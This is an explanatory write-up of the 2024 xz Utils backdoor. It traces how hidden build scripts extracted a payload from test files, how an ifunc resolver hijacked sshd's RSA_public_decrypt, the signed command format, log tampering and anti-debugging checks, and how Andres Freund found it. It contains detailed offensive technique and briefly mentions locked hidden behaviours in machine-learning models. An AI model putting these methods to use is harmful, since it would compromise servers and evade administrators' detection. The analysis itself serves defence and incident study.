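*The xz attack shell script* calls the result "a fairly plausible set of diffs, in case anyone thought to check". The lines also set a variable as if to record the outcome of a routine check, but a security list member who signed as Collin (2024), and who is not Lasse Collin, could find nothing that used it.

The altered file finds the test file by searching file contents for a pattern. It never contains the test file's name, so a developer who searched the archive for "bad-3-corrupt" would not have been led to the altered file.

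GitHub's page for each release offered the archives Tan had made and a pair of "source code" links, which, as Freund understood it, GitHub generates directly from the repository. The "source code" downloads lacked the altered file, so among the xz 5.6.0 downloads on the same page, only Tan's archives contained a working attack.

### From the test files to the library

The altered lines run only when someone builds liblzma from one of Tan's archives, as part of configure. They search the whole source folder for a file with a line that ends in four hash signs, five letters or digits, and four more hash signs. The only match is bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz.

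Next, the lines assemble a command from variables with dull names and run it at the end of configure. The command swaps tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores throughout the test file, which repairs the middle stream. It then decompresses the repaired file with xz, which a build machine probably already has, and runs the result, the first hidden script.

The first script is short, and its main task is to cut the second script out of good-large_compressed.lzma. It decompresses the file and then discards the filler by position. In version 5.6.1 it skips 1,024 bytes and keeps the next 2,048, and does this 16 times. It then skips another 1,024 and keeps the last 939. The sums are:

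16 × 2,048 + 939 = 33,707 bytes selected

17 × 1,024 = 17,408 bytes of filler skipped

The first script keeps only the end of the selected bytes, which it extracts with the tool tail. Tail normally treats a number as a count from the end, but treats a number with a plus sign in front as a starting position. Tan's script has the plus sign, so it starts at byte 31,233 and keeps 33,707 − 31,232 = 2,475 bytes. The two main analyses disagree on this step. Coldwind also has the script starting at byte 31,233, but *The xz attack shell script* describes it as keeping the final 31,233 bytes.

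The size of the payload supports Coldwind's reading. The payload is in the bytes that the first script discards at this stage, and it unpacks to 88,664 bytes. Fitting that much machine code into 31,232 bytes means compressing it a little under three to one, which is ordinary. If the script kept the final 31,233 bytes, the payload would have to fit into the remaining 2,474, a ratio of about 36 to one, and machine code does not compress nearly that much.

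The same calculation for both versions gives:

| | 5.6.0 | 5.6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes selected from the test file | 33,492 | 33,707 |
| First part, with the payload | 31,264 | 31,232 |
| Last part, with the second script | 2,228 | 2,475 |
| Payload after unpacking | 88,792 | 88,664 |

The 2,475 bytes are still not readable. The first script replaces every byte value with another according to a fixed table (in 5.6.0, for example, 5 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 1), then decompresses the result. The table is written out in the script, so it isn't secret. The substitution was probably meant to stop anyone who happened to extract the right bytes from recognising them as compressed data.

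The second script is much longer, and it runs twice. Freund (2024) clarified the order of events in a mailing list reply the day after his disclosure. The first run is at the end of configure, in the top folder of the source code, which the script recognises by a file that configure has just created there. The script checks whether the build is a suitable target and, if so, edits the Makefile for liblzma, the list of instructions for compiling the library. The compiler has not yet produced anything that the payload could join, so the first run only sets up the second.

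The malicious script adds lines at scattered places in the Makefile, under names that resemble the automatically generated ones around them. One long addition sets a series of variables as a distraction, then repeats the earlier steps of repairing the first test file, decompressing it and running the result. Part of that ending looks like a common linker option but belongs to a different command.

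The script runs a second time during compilation, in the liblzma folder. The file from configure is absent there, so the script takes its other branch. It opens the second test file again, selects the same 33,707 bytes and decrypts them with a variant of RC4, an old cipher, written in the text-processing language awk. It then decompresses the first part, stopping before the bytes of the second script, and produces an object file named liblzma_la-crc64-fast.o. The genuine object file has an underscore instead of a hyphen before "fast".

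To get this payload into the library, the script edits the text of crc64_fast.c, a real source file that computes checksums. It puts an underscore in front of one function's name and adds a few lines so that the renamed function calls the payload. The script passes the edited text directly to the compiler without saving it to disk. The compiler merges the payload into the object file it produces, and the script has it record the original file name in the debugging information. The script then makes a matching edit to a second checksum file, crc32_fast.c, but without adding another copy of the payload. *The xz attack shell script* suggests that the attacker wanted the two files to look alike in a debugger.

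If any of this fails, the script restores the genuine object files from copies it made. Otherwise, it deletes the copies, and the build links liblzma as usual. The C source on disk is unchanged. When sshd later loads the library, the payload takes over a function that sshd uses to check login keys.

All of this relied on standard command-line tools, so the build machine did not have to download anything or run an unfamiliar program, and monitoring its network traffic would not have revealed the attack.

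### The conditions for an infected build

During the first run, the second script stops as soon as one of its checks fails. It prints no message, and the build produces an ordinary liblzma. The checks kept the payload out of builds where it could not work and might have caused a visible error, and away from some of the people most likely to study it.

| Condition | How it lowered the chance of discovery |
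|---|---|
| Linux on an x86-64 processor | The payload is machine code for this processor, and linking it on another kind could have broken the build |
| gcc as the compiler and GNU ld as the linker | The script changes options for these tools, which others might reject |
| A Debian or RPM package build | Developers and investigators who compiled the archive by hand got a clean library |
| Support for indirect functions, and a shared library | The payload starts through the first and reaches sshd through the second, so without them it would be present but useless |
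| The expected text in the checksum code and Makefile | A distribution that had changed these files would be left alone, where a failed edit might have drawn attention |

Indirect functions are the start-up feature that Hans Jansen's patches had brought into liblzma in June 2023.

The script recognises a package build by checking for Debian's packaging instructions in the source folder or for a setting that RPM's build tools make on x86-64. Anyone who knows this can fake either sign in seconds, but investigators had no reason to try before the disclosure. Builds for Arch and Gentoo, which use neither packaging format, should have been clean. Freund thought the payload could probably work only on systems with glibc, the standard C library of most large distributions but not of some smaller ones.

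These conditions gave up many possible targets, but few with the patched sshd that the attack needed.

One of the checks looks for a file called crc_x86_clmul.h. Lasse Collin introduced that name on 11 January 2024 while tidying up, and *The xz attack shell script* infers that he accidentally broke a backdoor already in development, forcing the attacker to adapt it. This is possible given the amount of work involved, but the attacker had six weeks between the renaming and the release and could have written the check with the new name from the start.

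### New test files for 5.6.1

The payload in 5.6.0 had a fault that made a memory checker report errors, and fixing it meant replacing both test files. The replacement was awkward to explain because there is normally no reason to change test files that already work, and the new versions would differ from the old ones in thousands of unreadable bytes.

Tan wrote in the commit of 9 March 2024 that the original files came from random data generated on Tan's own machine, and that "a constant seed was used to recreate these files" to make them easier to reproduce. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, which always produces the same output from the same seed. The excuse was plausible because new random data would differ from the old everywhere, as anybody comparing the files would see. It also sounded conscientious and matched Tan's record, since Tan's second patch in 2021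 had dealt with reproducible builds.

The explanation is weak, though, because a seed is useless without the program that turns it into the file, and a reviewer could have asked Tan for that program. Collin seems to have learned this lesson, since he kept one harmless piece of Tan's test code from early 2024 in case someone adds "proper files along with a generator program".

The replaced files contained other changes besides the correction. Freund noticed that the payload in 5.6.1 no longer included the names of its internal functions, which made it harder to analyse. The first script now began by checking five times in a row that it was running on Linux. The attacker added a Linux check to the second script too, but left out the spaces around an equals sign, so the check had no effect. Whoever wrote these scripts was clearly skilled, but was also working in haste or without a careful colleague.

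The most important addition would have let the attacker update the backdoor without another such excuse. The new second script runs twice, and each time it searches the test folder for a file that contains a particular pair of short marker strings, with a different pair for each run. If it finds one, it takes the bytes between the markers, decodes and decompresses them, and runs the result as another script. No file in 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 contains either pair, so the search never found anything. Both Coldwind and *The xz attack shell script* conclude that this code was there for future updates. The attacker could have changed the backdoor by adding one more sample to a folder that already held many, with a line in the README to describe it. Each new archive would still have needed the altered build-to-host.m4, but Tan made the archives and could include it.

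## What the backdoor did inside the SSH server

A server with the infected liblzma behaved almost normally. The library still compressed and decompressed files, and sshd still authenticated users correctly. But when sshd checked certain keys, it called the attacker's code first. To arrange this, the attacker had to change an address in a table that the system fills in and then locks while sshd starts.

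### The address table and its lock

The dynamic loader may put a library in a different part of memory each time a program runs, so a compiled program looks up the addresses of library functions in a table called the global offset table, which has a slot for each outside function. When sshd calls a function such as RSA_public_decrypt, a short piece of connecting code reads the address in that function's slot and jumps there. Anyone who can change that address can redirect the call without changing the program's own instructions.

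The loader can fill each slot in the table the first time the program calls that slot's function. The table then has to stay writable while the program runs, so an intruder who finds a memory bug may be able to overwrite it. Distributions therefore build sshd with two hardening options, one that makes the loader fill every slot at start-up and one that makes the table read-only afterwards.

Most library code runs too late to change sshd's table of addresses. A library's constructors are functions that the loader calls automatically at start-up. But MaskRay's *GNU indirect function* (2021), an article by a developer of linking tools, explains that constructors run only after the loader has filled in all the addresses. By then, the table is read-only.

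An indirect function, or ifunc, allows code to run earlier. It lets a library offer several versions of one function and choose between them on the user's machine. The loader writes an ordinary function's address straight into the slot, but for an indirect function it first calls a small function in the library, the resolver, and writes in the address that the resolver returns. The resolver normally checks the processor's features and picks the fastest version that will work. The standard C library, glibc, does this for memcpy, which copies blocks of memory.

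MaskRay reproduces a list of rules for writing resolvers, including that a resolver must not call functions in other libraries. These are only guidelines for programmers, because a resolver is ordinary code and the loader runs whatever the library supplies.

The hardening of sshd helped the attacker. In *Maybe we should get rid of ifuncs*, a message to glibc's developers, Weinberg (2024) pointed out that the option to fill every slot at start-up also causes every loaded library's resolvers to be called then, while the tables are still writable. Without that option, a resolver might run much later or never. *The xz attack shell script* shows that the hidden build script added the option to liblzma if the packager's settings lacked it.

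### Why the June 2023 speed improvement mattered

The library computes two kinds of checksum, CRC32 and CRC64, to detect damaged data. Newer x86-64 processors have instructions that speed up the calculation, and Hans Jansen's patches used ifunc resolvers to take advantage of them. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, this change first shipped in 5.6.0, the same release that introduced the backdoor.

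Both resolvers check which features the processor supports, and in the genuine code they do this by calling a standard function named `__get_cpuid`. Securelist's *XZ backdoor story* explains that the malicious build changed this call to `_get_cpuid`, with one underscore fewer, and that the payload contained a function of that name. The processor check therefore started the attacker's code inside sshd before the table was locked.

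The change gave reviewers little reason for alarm. On a Fedora mailing list after the disclosure, one developer said he would expect ifunc in video software, but that in XZ Utils it seemed to be there only to let the payload in. Jones (2024) replied that it was suspicious in hindsight, but not generally so in a project that needs fast code for different processors. He also asked whether there is ever a valid reason for an ifunc to take control of functions in another library, and whether the loader could detect it.

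Users could have had the faster checksums without ifunc. MaskRay describes an alternative in which the library stores the chosen function's address in an ordinary variable and can set it at any suitable time. Lasse Collin dropped ifunc support in the clean 5.6.2 release, as Phoronix's *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed* reported. According to openSUSE's copy of the release notes, he did not do this for security reasons, even though the backdoor had relied on the code.

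robertdfrench, in *IFUNC'd up*, puts the blame for the attack on long-standing design decisions such as ifunc, rather than on XZ Utils. Florian Weimer, the glibc developer who first isolated the payload, was less convinced that ifunc was essential. In his reply to Weinberg, he wrote that OpenSSL, the cryptography library that sshd uses, has an official way to replace its RSA functions. On some systems, a function in liblzma with the same name as OpenSSL's would also have worked, because the loader would have found it first. He added that constructors run arbitrary code microseconds after the resolvers, and that a program can make a locked table writable again.

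Weinberg answered that he wanted to make such attacks easier to detect and did not expect to make them impossible. The attacker probably had other ways to take over the function, but those would have needed code that looks out of place in a compression library, while Jansen's patches looked like ordinary performance work. An automatic scan could notice a compression library that replaces OpenSSL's functions or copies their names.

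### How the payload took over RSA_public_decrypt

Running early created another difficulty for the attacker. The loader fills in addresses for the libraries first and the main program last. When it called liblzma's resolvers, it had not yet filled in sshd's own table, and it would have overwritten any false address that the payload put there. The payload therefore had to run again later, just as the loader reached the right slot. The sequence was as follows:

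1. The loader calls the CRC32 resolver. The payload raises a counter from 0 to 1 and returns the correct information about the processor.
2. The loader calls the CRC64 resolver. The counter now stands at 1, so the payload starts its main routine.
3. The main routine checks that it is running in sshd and looks for signs of debugging. If a check fails, it stops and sshd starts normally.
4. It searches the lists of function names in memory for functions it will need later. This was the slow step that led Freund to investigate.
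5. It adds itself to the loader's list of auditors, which are pieces of code that the loader notifies when it matches a function name to an address.
6. The loader begins to fill in sshd's table. When it reaches RSA_public_decrypt, the payload writes the address of its own function into the slot and then removes itself from the list.
7. The loader makes the table read-only, with the false address inside.

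*The xz attack shell script* gives a simpler account, in which the resolver searches the tables and replaces the entry itself. Freund traced a running copy and found the wait described in steps 5 and 6. Securelist later found the same mechanism in the payload's code.

The attacker disguised several of these steps. Reverse-engineering notes on Openwall (2024), the site that hosts the mailing list where Freund published his disclosure, show how the payload calls its main routine in step 2. It temporarily puts the routine's address in the slot for a harmless function named cpuid, calls cpuid, and then restores the slot. To someone reading the code, the call looks like just another query about the processor.

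The payload identifies the functions it searches for without storing their names as text. It passes each name it finds in memory, one character at a time, through a branching lookup structure called a trie, which returns a number for each name that matches. The number for "system", the function that runs a command, is 0x9F8. An analyst who lists the readable text in the library, a common first step with suspicious software, would not find the word "system" in the payload.

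Auditing is a legitimate feature of the loader that developers normally use by supplying a separate library. The payload instead wrote directly to the loader's private variables. It found them with a small disassembler, a tool that interprets machine code, which showed the memory addresses that the loader's instructions used.

Securelist's hook analysis, the third part of its series, lists two more functions that the payload could take over. One, RSA_get0_key, was a secondary target. The other, EVP_PKEY_set1_RSA, was not used by the OpenSSH server version that Securelist examined and may have been left over from the attacker's own key-generation tool.

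### What happened at login

RSA is a widely used system of paired keys. A public RSA key consists of two numbers, the modulus N and the exponent e. To check a signature s, the server computes

s^e mod N

and compares the result with a value derived from the signed message. RSA_public_decrypt does the calculation. The modulus usually has 2,048 bits or more and looks random, so the attacker could hide a message in it.

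The attacker still needed sshd to run this function on an attacker-chosen modulus before login. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, identified a way to do this in posts that another list member copied into Freund's mailing list thread. OpenSSH accepts certificates, in which an authority signs a user's public key to vouch for it. Unusually, each certificate includes the authority's own public key, and sshd checks the signature as soon as it reads the certificate. A stranger could therefore put any modulus in a certificate, and sshd would pass it to RSA_public_decrypt.

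The payload's replacement function then examined the modulus. Securelist found three numbers at the start of it, here called a, b and c, from which the payload calculated a command number:

command = a × b + c

The payload continued only if the result was 0, 1, 2 or 3. If all three numbers were 1, the result was command 2. The first two numbers have 32 bits each and the third has 64. A random modulus would therefore pass this test about once in 2^62 (4.6 billion billion) attempts, so ordinary users' keys would almost never pass.

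The payload next decrypted the rest of the message with ChaCha20, a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Every infected library contained that key, so the encryption only disguised the message. An Ed448 digital signature inside the message provided the real protection. Valsorda and Securelist both report that the payload checked the format first, then decrypted the message, and then checked the signature.

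If any check failed, the payload passed the call to the real RSA_public_decrypt, and sshd accepted or refused the key as usual. Freund's trace recorded this during a normal login. The call went from sshd to liblzma and then to OpenSSL's library, where it belonged. If the signature was valid, the payload carried out one of four commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | Enabled root login and took over the function that decides whether a key is acceptable, so that later keys could carry more commands |
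| 1 | Enabled root login and made sshd accept any password |
| 2 | Ran a command of the attacker's choice, under a chosen user and group |
| 3 | Closed the connection before login |

Root is the Linux account with full administrator rights.

The day after Freund disclosed the backdoor, Valsorda wrote that it was "RCE, not auth bypass". RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's machine. Some early reports described the backdoor as a way to bypass the login check, and Freund had left the question open because he had not analysed what the injected code looked for. With command 2, the attacker did not need a username, a password or a login session, so removing unknown accounts or turning off password logins would not have stopped the attack.

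Valsorda called his analysis preliminary, and Securelist later found that commands 0 and 1 did let the attacker bypass the login check. The backdoor could therefore both run code and bypass the login check, but only for someone who could sign the message.

The payload also concealed its use. After processing a message, it replaced the attacker's key with an empty one so that sshd would not record the malicious data. It could also take over sshd's logging function and filter the log messages. According to Securelist, it let messages about closed connections through, rewrote successful logins as failed attempts and discarded everything else. An administrator might have seen a failed login, which is common on a server connected to the internet.

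### A backdoor for one key holder

The infected library contained only the public half of the attacker's Ed448 key. Anyone who analysed the library could extract this key and use it to decrypt captured messages, but could not sign new ones. Researchers could therefore publish the full message format without giving anyone access to infected servers. If the backdoor had used a fixed password, anyone who read the first published analysis could have used it to get in. To test the whole sequence on their own machines, researchers had to replace the attacker's public key with one of their own. Cryptographers have designed hidden behaviours for machine-learning models that are locked in a similar way.

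Even the public key was hard to find. An x86 instruction that copies a value from one register (a small store inside the processor) to another can have two equivalent encodings, and the attacker used the choice between them to store one bit of the key. Securelist counted 456 such instructions spread across the payload's functions, one for each bit of a 57-byte Ed448 public key. A disassembler, which turns machine code into readable text, shows the same text for both encodings. Securelist's analysts at first thought the attacker had produced a public key before its private key, which should be impossible.

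The signed data also included a hash, or short fingerprint, of the target server's public key, so a message signed for one server would fail on any other unless the two shared a key. Someone who captured a message could presumably resend it to the same server, because the published format has no time stamp or one-time number, but this would only repeat the attacker's original command. Valsorda's description of the backdoor as "unreplayable" is therefore slightly too strong.

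The signature check also defeated scanning. Security researchers often look for a backdoor by sending a test message to many servers and watching for an unusual reply. Here, the server responded normally to any message without the right signature, even a well-formed one, and only the attacker could produce that signature. Valsorda concluded that a reliable network scanner was impossible unless someone found a bug in the backdoor. Slow logins were a possible clue, but a busy server or a poor connection could also cause them. Administrators had to examine the library on each machine.

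### How the payload avoided analysis

A program inherits named settings, called environment variables, from whatever started it. A server that systemd starts in the background usually has different settings from one that a developer starts by hand. The payload used such differences to stay dormant when someone might be examining it. The table lists the conditions Freund observed and the kind of analysis each would have hindered.

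| Condition that kept the payload dormant | Analysis it hindered |
|---|---|
| TERM, which describes the user's terminal, was set | Starting sshd by hand from a command line |
| The program path was not /usr/sbin/sshd | Loading liblzma into another program, or testing a copy of sshd in a different folder |
| LD_DEBUG or LD_PROFILE was set | Using the loader's own tools to trace or time its work |
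| LANG, which sets the language, was missing | Starting sshd with no environment variables at all |
| Certain debuggers were running | Pausing the program or recording it to follow each step |

The debugger check was unreliable. Freund found that the payload seemed to detect rr, which records a program so that a developer can replay it, but detected the common debugger gdb only in some situations. Part of the reason is a check described in the notes on Openwall. The payload searched its own code for software breakpoints, which a debugger sets by temporarily overwriting instructions.

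The backdoor also appeared not to work when LD_BIND_NOT was set. That variable tells the loader not to store the addresses it finds, so the failure may have been a side effect rather than the result of a deliberate check.

Securelist's first analysis instead lists only one forbidden variable, yolAbejyiejuvnup, set to a specific value that is also gibberish, and calls it a kill switch. No ordinary system would have this variable, so the attacker may have wanted a way to protect certain machines or to turn the payload off during testing. The analysis also gives the required path as /usr/bin/sshd. Freund's account is more reliable on both points, because he made the slowdown appear and disappear by changing TERM and LD_DEBUG while running /usr/sbin/sshd.

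These checks initially misled Freund. When he started sshd outside systemd, the slowdown disappeared, even though the payload had run briefly. The slowdown returned when he cleared the environment and set only LANG. He then used a tracing feature of Intel processors to record which instructions ran with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. Because the processor makes the recordings itself, he didn't need to insert breakpoints that the payload could detect.

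The checks could not hide everything, because they ran after the entry code in _get_cpuid. That code ran in any program that loaded the infected liblzma, including programs unrelated to SSH. In some configurations, the stack, where a program keeps temporary data, was not arranged as the attacker had expected. This caused crashes and the Valgrind errors that 5.6.1 was meant to fix, even where the backdoor would have stayed dormant.

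## How the backdoor was found and how far it had spread

Andres Freund found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring the speed of a database, and the payload inside sshd was disturbing his results. Other developers had already run into faults in the backdoored library but had accepted an innocent explanation for them.

### From a benchmark to a backdoor

Freund helps to develop PostgreSQL, an open-source database. In March 2024 he was reviewing a new feature that affected speed so little that he could measure the effect only on a machine doing almost nothing else. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (*Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln*, 2024) that the machine had no graphical programs running and should have been idle, but sshd kept making processor use jump for about half a second at a time.

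Some sshd activity was normal, because automated scanners constantly try to log in to any server they can reach over the internet. These attempts were no more frequent than usual and failed immediately, mostly because of wrong user names, but each one used far too much processor time.

Freund ran a profiler, a tool that shows which functions take up a program's time. It traced much of the time to liblzma but could not name the functions involved. Neither a lack of the debugging information that supplies function names nor code generated as the program ran explained this. Freund then remembered an odd error from a few weeks earlier. Around 27 February, a day after XZ Utils 5.6.0 entered Debian unstable, his automated PostgreSQL tests had begun to fail under the memory checker Valgrind. He had tried to find the cause but could not work through the tangled build scripts and was short of time,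 so he suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix it.

In a popular version of the story, Freund noticed that his own logins were half a second slow. When the systemd developer bluca wrote on LWN that a slow login had saved everyone, Freund replied that he had not noticed anything while logging in. He measured the delay only after the profiler had made him suspicious. In his disclosure, Freund timed a login attempt with a non-existent user name:

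- With a clean liblzma: 0.299 seconds
- With the backdoored liblzma: 0.807 seconds

The difference is 0.508 seconds. The program making the attempt used the same amount of processor time in both cases, so it must have spent the extra half-second waiting for the server.

Freund traced the delay to the payload's search through symbol tables, which match function names to their locations in memory. The search ran while sshd was starting. Because sshd starts a new copy of itself for every connection, each login attempt, including failed ones, repeated the search.

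Freund used the delay as his main test for whether the payload was active. He did not need to log in, because printing sshd's help text took about 0.5 seconds with the payload active and about 0.01 seconds without it. He needed a quick test because the delay kept disappearing. The payload stayed dormant when he started sshd from an ordinary command line, and rebuilding the package sometimes produced a clean library. Freund attributed the clean builds partly to a fault in the altered build instructions, which could fail when the computer ran many build steps at once.

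Freund remembers no single moment of discovery. Several times he thought he had an explanation, and then something else did not fit. The clearest sign was that the build compiled the same file more than once and replaced the result with a different one, about 50 kilobytes larger. Compilers normally produce the same output from the same input, so he concluded that something bad was going on. He still blamed Debian, because the code in the XZ Utils repository produced a clean library. He realised that the backdoor came from the project itself only when he found the altered build file in the upstream release archives.

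### Luck and skill

Freund wrote on the day of the disclosure that finding the backdoor had "required a lot of coincidences". He happened to need an idle machine, and on a desktop with a web browser open, other activity would probably have hidden the spikes. He had also switched off turbo boost, a feature that briefly raises a processor's speed, to make his measurements more consistent, and this made the spikes last longer. He thought a modern laptop might have finished the search too quickly for him to notice.

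Timing also helped Freund find the backdoor. His published trace shows version 5.6.0, which still contained the names of some of the payload's internal functions. Debian moved to 5.6.1 on 27 March, the day before he warned the distributions. That version had fewer clues and no longer caused the Valgrind errors.

Freund came across the symptom by chance, but he credited his work on the Linux kernel, libraries and databases with helping him understand how the parts fit together. Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher interviewed with him, thought most malware researchers would probably not have worked out what was happening. But Freund pointed out that he had the same skills in February and had not found the backdoor then. He was not sure he would have succeeded the second time if he had not remembered the Valgrind error.

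He had the ordinary tools of a developer who works on performance: a profiler, debugging information for the whole system, a processor that could record the instructions it ran, and automated tests that ran under a memory checker. Debian also let him rebuild the package from source and compare the results. Without that access, he could have reported a slow library, but proving that the release archive contained a backdoor would have been much harder.

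The attacker's mistakes mattered at least as much. The payload was slow enough to disturb the benchmark and had errors that triggered Valgrind warnings. Freund and others suspected that the planned change to libsystemd had rushed the attacker, and Freund thought that with more time the attacker might have made the payload fast enough to escape his notice. If he is right, the change helped expose the backdoor before it reached the stable releases that most servers run.

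### The warnings that came earlier

The Gentoo crashes of 24 February were the first public sign of trouble with 5.6.0. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* attributes them to a real bug in the new indirect-function code, so they probably had nothing to do with the backdoor. Tan committed two apparently genuine fixes for the bug on 5 March. The bug still helped the attacker because it gave developers an ordinary reason to expect faults in that part of the library.

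The second warning was a set of errors caused by the backdoor itself. *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (Scott, 2024), reported to Fedora early on 4 March, said that about 130 of roughly 1,000 tests had begun to fail in Performance Co-Pilot, a system-monitoring project. Valgrind was reporting that liblzma wrote to memory where it should not. Richard W.M. Jones, the Fedora developer whom Tan had been urging to adopt 5.6.0, could not reproduce the errors with XZ Utils' own tests.

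That afternoon he found the errors in another project, and a few minutes later he had reduced the problem to a program that did nothing except load liblzma. Valgrind still reported 112 errors. Its report included _get_cpuid, the function through which the attacker's code started, but the name meant little to anyone who did not already suspect it, because a checksum library has good reason to detect which features a processor supports.

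The errors seemed to involve indirect functions, so Jones turned that feature off and rebuilt the package. He had a workaround less than 15 hours after the first report. Jones (2024) also warned Fedora's developers about possible memory corruption and asked for a better trace of the fault. He explained that Fedora had put 5.6.0 into its next release at the XZ author's request because it was supposed to be a safe change. Scott confirmed the next day that his tests were passing again.

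The workaround also disabled the backdoor, because the hidden build script did nothing if indirect functions were turned off. Nobody in Fedora knew this, and Jones kept the bug report open because he didn't consider the workaround a proper fix.

Jones and his colleagues had also told Tan about the errors. On 8 March Tan committed a supposed fix to the checksum code and blamed indirect functions for the errors. The actual repair was in the two test files he replaced shortly afterwards. When 5.6.1 came out on 9 March, Jones credited the published fix with the improvement, and Fedora closed the report that day. Fedora then turned indirect functions back on in its development branch, which restored the backdoor.

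On 29 March another developer, Eric Blake, added a comment to the closed report saying that Tan had used the report to justify enlarging the backdoor. Mark Wielaard, who works on Valgrind, read the false fix the next day and found it "somewhat plausible". He doubted he would have recognised it as suspicious, although there was no good reason for the fault to appear only under Valgrind. Valgrind has its own problem with indirect functions, so a developer could reasonably have blamed the tool. Posting to a Valgrind mailing list as Mark W. (2024), he asked users to always investigate the memory errors that Valgrind reports.

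That advice is sound, but Jones had investigated. He reproduced the fault, isolated it, warned other developers and contacted the maintainer, who is normally the best person to explain an error in a library. Jones (2024) later thought it very unlikely that Fedora would have found the injected code even after days of inspecting the archive. Someone could have tried to trace the fault to the exact instruction that caused it, but there was little reason to after version 5.6.1 made it disappear.

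### Which distributions shipped it

Freund disclosed the backdoor 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. By then the affected versions had reached several development and fast-moving distributions, but none of the conservative releases that most companies run on their servers. The backdoor could work only if a distribution's build had put the payload into liblzma and its sshd loaded that library.

| Distribution | Affected versions and dates | Could the backdoor work in sshd? |
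|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 5.6.0 from 26 February, then 5.6.1 from 27 March until the rollback on 28 March | Yes |
| Debian testing | 5.6.0 from 5 March until the rollback | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide, the development branch for Fedora 41 | 5.6.0 from late February until the workaround, then 5.6.1 from 9 March until the disclosure | Yes, except while the workaround was in place |
| Fedora 40 before release | First two builds of 5.6.0, available to default installations from about 2 to 6 March | Probably, until users installed the third build |
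| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | From 7 to 28 March | openSUSE treated them as exposed |
| Arch Linux and Gentoo | 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 during March | No |
| Debian stable, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, SUSE Linux Enterprise and openSUSE Leap | None | No |

The openSUSE dates come from Meissner's (2024) *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, which explains that SUSE builds its enterprise system and Leap separately from Tumbleweed. In Freund's Mastodon thread (AndresFreundTec), someone who had examined Arch's copies of liblzma reported finding no backdoor in the checksum functions.

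Fedora 40 is harder to classify because official statements disagree. Red Hat (2024) said on 30 March that the beta contained two affected packages but did not appear to be affected by the exploit. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094*, its record of the vulnerability, lists only Fedora 41 and Rawhide. A commenter on Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* pointed out that Fedora 40 enabled testing updates by default, so anyone who installed it normally and updated in early March could have received the second build.

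In his early March warning, Jones listed both of the early Fedora 40 builds among those with the Valgrind fault, which came from the payload. Those two builds therefore almost certainly contained the backdoor, but the third did not. Fedora 40 was in its beta freeze when 5.6.1 appeared, so it kept the third build and, by what Jones called luck, escaped the second version of the backdoor.

A machine with an affected package had not necessarily been broken into, because the attacker also needed to reach its SSH service over a network, which many test machines and home computers do not allow. No one has publicly reported the attacker using the backdoor. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* said Freund had apparently caught it in time, but warned that it was too soon to be sure.

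The lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware, because the payload could hide its use from sshd's logs. The Government of British Columbia passed on openSUSE's warning that a breach probably could not be detected on the machine itself. It also strongly recommended replacing any passwords or keys that an intruder could have copied.

### What might have happened otherwise

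Alex Stamos, a computer scientist, likened the backdoor to a master key that could have opened any of the hundreds of millions of computers running SSH. That figure is an upper limit, because many of those machines did not meet the payload's conditions.

The attacker also needed the new versions to enter stable releases and stay there undetected. The nearest was Ubuntu 24.04, due in April, and Tan had asked for it to include 5.6.1. Fedora 40 was also close to release, but Jones had accidentally disabled the backdoor in its build, so the attacker would have needed a later update to restore it. Debian's next stable release did not come out until 2025. By then the change to libsystemd would probably have closed the backdoor's route into sshd, unless the attacker had found another one.

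If the backdoor had spread to more servers, more people would have been profiling sshd and someone else might have found it, although Tan would also have had more time to make the code faster. The backdoor could realistically have compromised a very large number of servers, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely that was.

### The first days of the response

Freund sent a preliminary report to Debian's security team while he still thought the problem was specific to Debian. He then warned a private mailing list where distributions share security problems before they are made public. Red Hat assigned the identifier CVE-2024-3094, and one of the distributions notified CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

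Freund did not report the problem to XZ Utils, where a normal bug report would also have gone to Tan. According to a post copied into the Mastodon thread, Tan had added a notice to XZ for Java the day before the disclosure, asking people to report vulnerabilities privately.

The discovery stayed private for about a day. Replying to Freund on the public list, Tavis Ormandy asked whether the private list should have forwarded the report to the public one immediately. One reason for waiting was that people were still making discoveries and improving the wording. Freund apologised for publishing just before a holiday weekend. An earlier announcement would have given administrators more time but left them less sure which systems to fix. Distributions had already begun to withdraw the package on 28 March, in updates that Tan could have seen.

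Package managers normally install only a higher version number, so the distributions had to give the old code a higher number than the backdoored release. Debian named its replacement 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1. openSUSE used 5.6.1.revertto5.4, and Ana (2024), from its release team, told users to check for that version and then restart their machines, because a running program keeps the library it has already loaded in memory even after an update replaces the file.

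The distributions' own build machines had also been running the affected software. Debian stopped its builds on 30 March and reinstalled the machines with its stable version. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests that Debian feared the malware might have escaped the isolated environment in which packages are built. Sourceware, which hosts development tools including Valgrind, reset the affected systems it used for automatic builds, although it had found no compromise. Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, delayed the 24.04 beta by a week and rebuilt all its packages because it could not rule out that the backdoor had altered other programs during compilation.

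These precautions were reasonable, although they took a lot of work and guarded against something the known payload did not do. Nobody had fully analysed the code, and a compromised build machine could have added a new backdoor when building clean source.

GitHub suspended Tan's and Collin's accounts and disabled the project's repository. This stopped downloads of the malicious archives from GitHub, but it also removed the public record that investigators needed. Wielaard could not open the commit containing the false Valgrind fix until another commenter found it on Collin's own server.

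### Collin's audit and the clean releases

Collin's first statement, which Solar Designer copied into Freund's mailing list thread on 30 March, gave only the basic facts about the malicious archives and Tan's access. Collin stopped bug reports from going to Tan the same day and removed the web address that had pointed to Tan's version of the home page.

According to Collin's page on Tukaani, GitHub restored his account on 2 April and the repositories a week later. GitHub had closed every open proposal from contributors and listed him as the person who closed them. When he tried to reopen them on 12 April, GitHub closed them again and attributed the closures to him again.

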